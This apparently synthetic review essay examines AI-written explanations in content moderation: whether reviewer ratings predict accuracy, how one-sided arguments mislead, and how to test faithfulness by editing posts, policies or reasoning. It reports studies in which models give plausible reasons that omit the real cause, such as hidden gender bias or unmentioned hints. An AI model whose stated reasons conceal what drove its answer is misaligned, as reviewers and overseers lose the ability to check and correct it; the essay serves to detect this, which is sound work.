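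Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind, even on the harmless posts, the only ones where trusting the explanation would lead a reviewer to a wrong decision. Each setting had about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts (80 posts and 25 reviewers), so an increase in accepted errors as large as the one in the invented example would have been obvious. The violating posts with misplaced highlights are a weaker test, because a reviewer who believed those explanations would still decide correctly.

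The main limit is that the explanations came from human annotation. The best available model for producing them had an F1 score of about 53 percent, and Calabrese and colleagues feared that so many errors would hide the effect of good explanations. Their result is therefore evidence about mostly correct explanations, and a platform would need to check whether its own model's explanations are as accurate. Reviewers' accuracy was also measured against crowd workers' labels, so some decisions counted as wrong may have applied the policy correctly.

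No setting showed the verdict without an explanation. But the generic explanations also told reviewers that the post supposedly broke a rule, and they saved no time, so the saving probably came from the highlighting.

The order of the settings mattered too. All three reviewers who became slower with structured explanations had seen that setting first, and reviewers who saw it later were more likely to become faster (r = 0.66). Twelve of the 25 said the posts differed from their usual work, so reviewers probably needed time to adjust during the first block. Because Calabrese and colleagues balanced the order, the average time saving should be roughly right. But each reviewer's result mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of practice, so we can't conclude that structured explanations slow down one reviewer in eight.

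The survey behind the 84 percent figure, as described, let reviewers choose generic explanations, structured explanations or no preference. Calabrese and colleagues conclude that reviewers prefer structured explanations to none, but "no explanation" was not an option. The reviewers did prefer the kind that made them faster, so their opinion was a good guide to speed, though it would have been a poor guide to accuracy, which stayed the same.

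### Arguments for the wrong answer

A written explanation can argue for a verdict, whereas highlights only mark words. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* tested the effect of such arguments on 2,400 crowd workers. The researchers had GPT-3 write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one arguing that the tweet was hateful and one arguing that it was not. Separate groups of workers rated the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5 with and without an explanation, and those who saw an explanation also rated how sound it was. The table gives the results for the simpler of two prompts.

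| Tweets labelled | Explanation argues | Soundness of explanation | Hatefulness of tweet, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-hateful | hateful | 3.49 | 3.16 → 3.64 |
| non-hateful | non-hateful | 3.14 | 3.16 → 2.73 |
| hateful | hateful | 3.70 | 3.96 → 3.94 |
| hateful | non-hateful | 2.35 | 3.96 → 3.57 |

For the non-hateful tweets, people rated the arguments that the tweets were hateful as sounder than the arguments that they were not. A platform that chose explanations by soundness would have picked the ones that made these tweets seem more hateful. People also considered hateful tweets less hateful after reading arguments that the tweets were acceptable, even though they rated those arguments at only 2.35.

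"Wrong" is a loose term here because many of these tweets are debatable. The original annotators disagreed on half of the 100 tweets, and people who saw no explanation rated the non-hateful ones 3.16 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale.

The study also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets. It counts a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. Some of these disagreements would have occurred even without explanations. Suppose each rater has a two-in-three chance of siding with the majority view on the 50 disputed tweets, and everyone agrees about the rest. Two panels of three would then reach different majorities on 38 percent of the disputed tweets, or 19 percent of all tweets. The shifts in average hatefulness are better evidence, because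 they have a direction that chance disagreement would not produce.

When people saw both arguments side by side, the average for non-hateful tweets was 3.14, almost the same as with no explanation. However, the pairs produced with the more elaborate prompt averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants did not scroll down to read them in full.

*BiasX* (2023) measured decisions more directly. 454 crowd workers decided whether to allow or restrict 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The workers were split into four groups, which saw no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, explanations by experts, or explanations by GPT-3.5. The figures for the workers who saw no explanation are calculated from the gains that the paper reports.

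| Correct decisions | No explanation | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic posts | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless posts that look toxic | 72.4% | 77.7% | 80.1% |

The experts' explanations helped with both kinds of hard post, the harmless and the subtly toxic. The model's explanations helped with the harmless posts but not with the subtly toxic ones, for which only 60 percent of its explanations were correct. In one case the model explained a toxic post as harmless, and correct decisions fell from 55.4 to 39.8 percent. The paper's abstract reports that the model's explanations produced a gain of 2.4 points on "hard toxic examples", but that figure matches the average change over both kinds of hard post.

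Crowd workers who saw the experts' explanations judged posts with subtle stereotypes correctly 7.7 percentage points more often than those who saw the model's. But nearly equal shares of the two groups, 78.1 and 77.1 percent respectively, agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes.

Explanations also made these crowd workers four to five seconds slower per post. Reading time does not seem to be the reason, since workers also slowed by about four seconds when the explanation only named the targeted group in one or two words. The researchers interpret the delay as extra thought, which they wanted to encourage. A platform that judged explanations by speed alone would have rejected the experts' explanations, which improved decisions most.

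### When people prefer the less helpful explanation

Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an AI that misjudged a quarter of the plates. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates it considered similar. Of the participants who saw both kinds, 68 percent found the lists more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48 percent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 percent with the similar plates. When the AI was right, accuracy was about the same with both kinds (81 and 78 percent), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

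Participants' opinions were a better guide to whether explanations helped at all. They found the AI more helpful with explanations than without, and they were also more accurate when they had explanations.

In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, which forced them to study the explanations. Preferences reversed, and 62 percent chose the AI that showed similar plates. A rating session also makes reviewers study every explanation, so their scores may differ from those they would give after using the same explanations in a busy queue.

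Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people from university classes a model's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. The most popular format, with 13 votes, states a plan and then carries it out. Plain step-by-step reasoning got 11 votes. But participants located the planted error 57.1 percent of the time with the plan and 95.5 percent of the time with the plain steps. These percentages are consistent with 12 of 21 cases and 21 of 22, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Participants also raised more false alarms with the plan (19.2 percent against 7.7), but that probably means only five cases against two.

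The 50 gave a better answer to a more specific question. When they were asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 chose the plain steps, more than chose any other format.

The other study of displayed reasoning, Schröppel's *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), is less conclusive. Schröppel divided a model's solutions to maths problems into self-contained steps. Participants rated this version 5.83 out of 7 for usefulness and the ordinary version 5.43. They correctly judged 62 percent of the solutions with the new version and 68 percent with the ordinary one, but the difference was not significant. The version rated more useful therefore did not measurably improve participants' judgements, but we cannot conclude that it made them worse.

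### Explanations for both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who cannot easily check an answer. High school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. Those who saw explanations also said whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

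| What people saw with the answer | Found it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is about one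 standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The helpfulness ratings are still a reason for caution. The one-sided argument had the highest rating and also the highest acceptance of wrong answers. The full reasoning had the lowest rating, yet it tied with the arguments for and against for the highest accuracy, 60.4 percent. People may often have called an explanation helpful simply because they found it convincing: those who found the full reasoning helpful believed the answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who did not find it helpful.

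The study of illegal-content reports by Sekwenz and colleagues provides stronger evidence for showing both sides. When the AI was wrong, showing both sides led to correct choices 28 percentage points more often than showing a single suggestion. When the AI was right, 82.0 percent chose correctly with both sides and 86.7 percent with the single suggestion, a difference that may be due to chance. If we take both differences at face value, showing both sides gives more correct choices overall unless the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. Decisions also took longer with both sides, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

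People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them most. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the admission test for American law schools with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. They rated the language model's explanations highest and were most accurate with them. They were right 72.5 percent of the time with those explanations, compared with 55.5 percent with explanations by experts and 48.5 percent with only the model's answer.

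The results may be mixed because explanations help mainly when people can use them to check an answer, an argument Lim and colleagues cite from Fok and Weld. A law school question contains the text the reasoning has to fit, so a careful reader can test each step. The high school graduates often lacked the knowledge to do so. By this argument, a moderation explanation should be most useful when it quotes the post and cites a policy clause, because a reviewer can check both in seconds.

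### How far this applies to trained reviewers

Of these studies, only the Snapchat experiment tested employed reviewers, and it found no increase in errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers saw highlights, which cannot persuade someone of a wrong verdict the way a paragraph can. The evidence that written arguments mislead comes from crowd workers and other people without policy training. None of the experiments tested the case that now matters most to platforms, which is employed reviewers reading explanations written by a model.

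People who already know the answer probably depend less on explanations. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew a solution immediately judged 80 percent of answers correctly without an explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Every kind of explanation raised accuracy when participants said they could not solve the problem, by between 4.5 and 12 points. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, and trained reviewers may similarly gain little from explanations on routine posts.

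Reviewers have more to gain from explanations of posts they do not fully understand. The Snapchat reviewers named slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context as common reasons for doubt. But reviewers are also least able to tell whether an explanation is right in these cases. If an explanation describes an unfamiliar word as a slur, a reviewer can look the word up or trust the model, and she is more likely to trust it when her queue is crowded.

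General professional experience is not enough for people to reliably recognise a model's wrong answers. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, health care and consulting to judge a model's answers to reasoning questions. They recognised right answers 71 to 81 percent of the time, depending on length, but wrong answers only 25 to 54 percent of the time. The researchers had planted the errors in the conclusions and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two did not match. Participants did best with answers of medium length, but there were only seven wrong answers, so this may reflect the particular answers more than their length.

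These experiments also lasted hours at most, whereas a reviewer may work with the same model for months. She could learn where it tends to fail, or get into the habit of accepting its verdicts because they are usually right. A platform can find out which happens by regularly adding a few posts that the model is known to have judged wrongly to the queue and tracking how many of those verdicts its reviewers accept.

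### When rated usefulness is still worth having

Ratings can help predict whether reviewers will use an explanation, and even an accurate explanation can't improve their decisions if they ignore it. At Snapchat, 15 of the 25 reviewers said they consistently used the structured explanations, which most of them preferred, while only two said so of the generic ones.

Ratings also help developers find confusing phrases, which a decision test won't identify, though it may show that explanations slow reviewers down. The developers can see what to rewrite when explanation B gets a clarity score of 2 and a comment that "poster seeming against" has two meanings. They can then check that the new version keeps the point about the exception.

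Early screening is another good use of ratings. A platform with eight candidate prompts can have reviewers score a few dozen explanations from each, then run the decision test only on the best two. Excluding prompts for definite faults, such as citing clauses that do not exist, is safer than excluding them for a low average score. In the study by Palod and colleagues, screening for helpfulness would have removed the full reasoning, although no other format led to higher accuracy. The question put to reviewers should also be specific, since participants in the study by Lim and colleagues gave a better answer when asked about finding errors than when asked about their overall preference.

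After a decision test, the platform can check whether its usefulness scale works. For each wrong verdict, the analyst compares how often reviewers accepted it with and without the explanation. If the scale works, high-scoring explanations should reduce acceptance of wrong verdicts more than low-scoring ones do. If they do, the platform can rely on the scores for routine monitoring and repeat the decision test when the model or the policy changes. If high-scoring explanations increase acceptance of wrong verdicts, reviewers are scoring persuasiveness, and the platform should rewrite the scale before using it to choose explanations.

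## Checking whether the explanation gives the model's real reason

Inaccurate explanations of how a model reached its verdicts can still improve reviewers' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they would trust verdicts that came with highlighted words and doubt those that came with highlighted punctuation. But the highlights would contain no information about why the model reached its verdicts.

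Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness separately from plausibility, and without asking people to judge the explanations. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This argument is slightly too strong. A reviewer who knew from earlier tests that a model ignores one exception could recognise a false claim that it had considered that exception, even if she understood nothing else about the model. But she would know this from the tests, not from the explanation.

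### Why ratings cannot settle the question

The argument against using ratings to establish faithfulness has three premises:

1. A reviewer who scores an explanation has only the post, the policy, the verdict and the text of the explanation.
2. Two models could reach the same verdict for different reasons and write the same text.
3. If everything the reviewer has is the same, her scores will be the same, apart from random error.

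It follows that her scores cannot show which of the two models gave its real reason.

In a normal rating session, the reviewer has what is described here. The argument would still hold if she also saw the chain of thought, because two models could write the same chain of thought too.

Models can write the same explanation for different reasons, and *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. A model that did choose the younger applicant for her skills could have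 written the first set of explanations word for word.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which seems to rule this out. Even if that were true, models with different reasons might differ only on other posts, and the argument depends only on their agreeing about the post being rated. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the assumption is also hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

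If the reasoning concludes that the exception applies but the verdict is still "violates", a reviewer can tell from that single case that the reasoning does not account for the verdict. An invented policy clause does not show whether the explanation is faithful, because the model may have relied on the clause it invented.

### What a reviewer can learn from many cases

A reviewer who reads hundreds of explanations has more than one case to go on, and she may notice stated reasons that do not fit the pattern of verdicts. If the model's explanation for removing "Ruritanians are rats" is that the sentence compares a nationality to vermin, but the model allows "Freedonians are rats", she has good evidence that the stated reason is incomplete.

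Recent research supports part of this reply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and moral dilemmas. The observers were five other language models, which predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The researchers report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

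gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, for example, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33 percent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, so they probably contain some information that an outsider could not have guessed.

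However, all five observers made wrong predictions after reading about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

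People may also trust the wrong explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers infer from an explanation how GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would answer related questions. On yes-or-no questions, the inferences matched the model's answers about 80 percent of the time, and more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate inferences. The models are old, but the result is a reason not to substitute plausibility scores for this test.

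Reviewers are also unlikely to discover in an ordinary rating session that an explanation doesn't match the model's real reason. Suppose one model removes every post that puts a nationality next to an animal, and another applies the actual policy, which makes an exception for posts that quote an insult to condemn it. If 2 percent of the posts in a 200-post session fall under the exception, the two models might disagree on only four posts. A reviewer could easily miss those four or take them for ordinary mistakes. Even if she noticed the pattern, her usefulness and clarity scores would not record it.

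A study can gather evidence on whether an explanation gives the model's real reason by asking reviewers to read it and then predict the model's verdict on a closely related post. The researchers compare these reviewers' accuracy with that of reviewers who predicted without the explanation. Good predictions would not prove that the explanation gives the real reason, because it could name a feature that merely tends to occur together with the real cause.

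### How often stated reasons omit what mattered

Researchers can measure how often models leave out a cause by adding a known one to the prompt. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports a test in which Anthropic gave two reasoning models exam questions with hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

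*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the private reasoning of 12 open-weight models with the answers they show users, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The two texts diverged in 55.4 percent of these cases overall, with rates from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. The rate was 93.0 percent for gpt-oss-120b, which is from the model family OpenAI used to develop gpt-oss-safeguard. The study did not test gpt-oss-safeguard itself, but a platform whose reviewers rate only the short visible rationale should still check whether the chain of thought gives the same reasons.

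These rates are not estimates for moderation. Exam questions with planted hints are unusual, and some models may have chosen the suggested wrong answer without the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* also limits its conclusion to tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Many moderation verdicts are probably easy enough to be among those tasks, so the conclusion probably still applies to them.

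An explanation can also mention something that was not a reason for the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore instructs its model judges to accept a mention of the hint only if the answer depended on it. Explanation B's remark about the exception needs the same check.

### Changing the post

The most direct test is to change a feature of the post and run the model again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful about a feature if it mentions the feature when the change alters the decision and leaves it out when the change makes no difference.

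In the post about the man on the bus, we can replace the condemning words, "I am ashamed of my city", with "I got off at the station", which is about as long and condemns nobody. Because a model's answers vary, we run each version 100 times and count the verdicts.

Suppose the model answers "violates" 78 times for the original post and 96 times for the altered one. The difference of 18 points has a margin of error of about 9, so the condemnation influenced the verdict, and B's remark that the exception "maybe applies" reflects a real doubt. If the model had answered "violates" 96 times for both, that doubt would have had no visible effect, and B would be unfaithful on this point despite its high score for usefulness.

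For explanation A, removing the condemning words is less informative. A does not mention them, and the verdict could stay the same whether the model ignores the exception or mistakes the user's disgust for approval. A clearer condemnation helps to separate the two:

| Last sentence of the post | Verdict if the model ignores the exception | Verdict if it mistook disgust for approval |
|---|---|---|
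| "I am ashamed of my city." | violates | violates |
| "I got off at the station." | violates | violates or allowed |
| "I am ashamed that nobody defended them." | violates | allowed |

If the last version changes the verdict, the model applies the exception when it recognises a condemnation, and A probably left out a step that mattered.

We should also test the reason A does give, the comparison with rats. Deleting "rats" would leave an incomplete sentence. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes this problem with deleting slurs from hateful posts, and replaces them with neutral words. "Ruritanians are good cooks" would be grammatical, but the user would then be ashamed of his city because someone had praised Ruritanians, which could sound hostile. Matton and colleagues' method assumes that each concept in a text can change without affecting the others, but in this post the insult and the condemnation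 depend on each other.

The test needs controls, because any edit may change the model's answer. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose among several candidates and name a fact that was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one group of three open models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). But the effect was not significant in a second group of models, or when the first group chose among six candidates instead of four.

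The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence had a larger effect on the model's choice when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. Without the controls, some of these changes would have looked like evidence for the stated reason. A moderation study should likewise include a harmless edit of the same size, such as changing "on my bus" to "on my train".

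Rastogi also found that an early version of the program used to read the models' replies returned the option a model had just rejected in 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked. Anyone who runs such a test should read a sample of replies to check that the program records the right verdicts.

Even a careful test can miss a real cause. If a post breaks two rules, removing either violation may leave the verdict unchanged even though the model used both. If the verdict does change, the model may have reacted to the word "ashamed" without recognising that the insult was being condemned. Testing several different ways of condemning the insult would help to show which happened.

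Testing only the features an explanation mentions will also miss others that affected the answer. Matton and colleagues have a language model list the concepts in a question and change each one. They then compare each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations cite it. For moderation, researchers could at least change the nationality, the dialect and the user's apparent political side, though no list can cover every feature that might have mattered.

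### Changing the policy

Some moderation models read the policy each time they run, so researchers can also change the policy instead of the post. In the example of the man on the bus, they would delete the exception for condemning dehumanising speech. If the model answers "violates" equally often with and without the exception, the exception probably did not affect its decision. This method avoids awkward edits to the post, but a model may still apply an exception it learned in training after researchers delete it from the policy.

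*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) shows why such a test is worthwhile. In the study, four models judged the same texts under three separate rules, about offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions for causing harm. When the rules on intent and instructions called for different verdicts on a text, the models often gave the same verdict under both. The models also tended to flag joking or quoted language under the rule on wording, although that rule generally excluded it.

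A model that behaves like this can cite whichever rule it is given without applying it. The exact error rates are less certain, because Zhang and colleagues derived the correct verdicts from another language model's scores. For one dataset, these verdicts matched the original labels 70 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the rule.

### Inserting a flaw into the reasoning

If a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes with it. Han, Lee and Do (2026) did this in *RFEval* with 12 open models and 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. They recorded a model's normal reasoning and answer, then started its reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer and let the model continue.

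A model passes if its output is coherent both times and the flawed argument changes either its further reasoning or its answer. It may depart from the argument only if it identifies the flaw. A model that continues from the argument and then gives its original answer without comment fails, because its answer did not come from the written reasoning.

For a moderation version, we could take a condemning post that the model has correctly allowed and insert this sentence into the model's reasoning: "The user is ashamed that Ruritanians live in his city, so he agrees with the man." If the reasoning then continues as if this claim were true, a change to "violates" means the verdict follows the reasoning, while a verdict that is still "allowed" must have been produced by something else.

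Han and colleagues found that 49.7 percent of outputs failed the faithfulness test. The best model, Qwen3-32B, passed 73.3 percent of the time, while gpt-oss-20b passed 32.1 percent and gpt-oss-120b 27.5 percent. On legal questions, perhaps the closest to moderation, the two gpt-oss models did better, at 59.1 and 39.6 percent respectively. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, so a platform should repeat the test when its supplier retrains the model.

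By the pass rule's printed formula, a model that openly rejects the flawed argument and defends its original answer also fails, because neither its position nor its answer has changed. Rejecting a flawed argument is good reasoning, so a moderation study should count these cases separately. Most failures came from incoherent outputs, however, so this weakness probably does not explain the low pass rates.

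Even when the test shows that a verdict follows the written reasoning, an unmentioned feature, such as the nationality in the post, may have determined what the model wrote. The test does not apply to a rationale that comes after the verdict, since later text cannot have caused the verdict. It also requires control over the model's reasoning, which suppliers of closed models generally do not allow.

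### Asking the model about its own reasons

Researchers can also question a model about the reasons it has given. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four small and medium-sized models whether texts were toxic and why. In separate prompts, they showed each model its own reasons and asked whether it needed more reasons. If the model had judged the text toxic, they also asked whether each reason would be enough by itself.

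The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified its complete set of reasons as sufficient for at least 89 percent of texts in every dataset, but it usually classified single reasons as insufficient. Llama-3.1-8B often answered that no more reasons were needed and then supplied some anyway. The two other models frequently repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

These answers show that a model can give a plausible list of reasons but fail to defend it consistently when asked simple questions. They do not show what caused the verdicts, because Mothilal and colleagues compared the models with an ideal human reasoner and did not test whether altering a text would change the verdict. A model could score well by consistently defending an invented reason.

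Their standard can also penalise good reasoning, because they expect each reason for calling a text toxic to be sufficient alone. Explanation A depends on two facts, that Ruritanians are a nationality and that the post compares them to rats, and neither fact alone would make the post break the policy.

None of these tests examines the model's internal activity. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model writes its explanation in a separate computation from the one that produced its answer. If the explanation omits a known cause, the computation that wrote it may never have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it. A developer who wants to repair the explanations needs to know which happened and would have to study the model's internal activity to find out, but a platform deciding whether to rely on them can act on the omission in either case.

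### When a sound justification is enough

A user who appeals wants to know whether his post broke the rules. If it did, and the notice correctly explains how, he may gain little from knowing how the model reached its decision. Similarly, we judge a court ruling mainly by the reasons it gives, not by what first persuaded the judge.

Huang (2024) notes in *Content Moderation by LLM* that people can reasonably disagree about the correct verdict in hard cases, as US Supreme Court justices did in 26 of 43 free speech cases over 20 years. Huang argues that the legitimacy of such decisions depends on good reasons and on users' participation in the process, and sees writing those reasons as one of the best uses of language models.

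This is a strong argument for notices and appeals, and it gives reviewers a task they can do well. They can check a justification against the post and the policy without knowing anything about the model:

| Question for the reviewer | Explanation A |
|---|---|
| Does the cited rule exist? | Yes, the policy bans dehumanising people by nationality. |
| Does it apply to what is in the post? | Yes, the post contains a comparison of Ruritanians to rats. |
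| Does the policy as a whole support the verdict? | No, the exception for condemning such speech makes the post acceptable. |

The last question is the most important, because a model can usually find some rule that seems to support its verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares the passages that two models cited from Bluesky's moderation policy. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, one more often cited the definition of rudeness, and the other more often cited the exceptions to it. A policy specialist can decide which passage should take priority without knowing whether either model based its verdict on the passage it cited.

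A sound justification is not always enough, even for a notice, because the Digital Services Act requires the notice to state the facts relied on in the decision. A platform that writes a new justification afterwards should therefore have a person or a system make the decision again on that basis. Developers also need to know the real cause of a mistake to prevent the next one.

The greatest danger is unequal treatment. Suppose a model removes posts in which users call Ruritanians rats, but allows the same posts about Freedonians. Every removal has a sound justification, so reviewers who read the explanations would rightly answer yes to all three questions. To discover the bias, someone has to change the nationality in the posts and run the model again.
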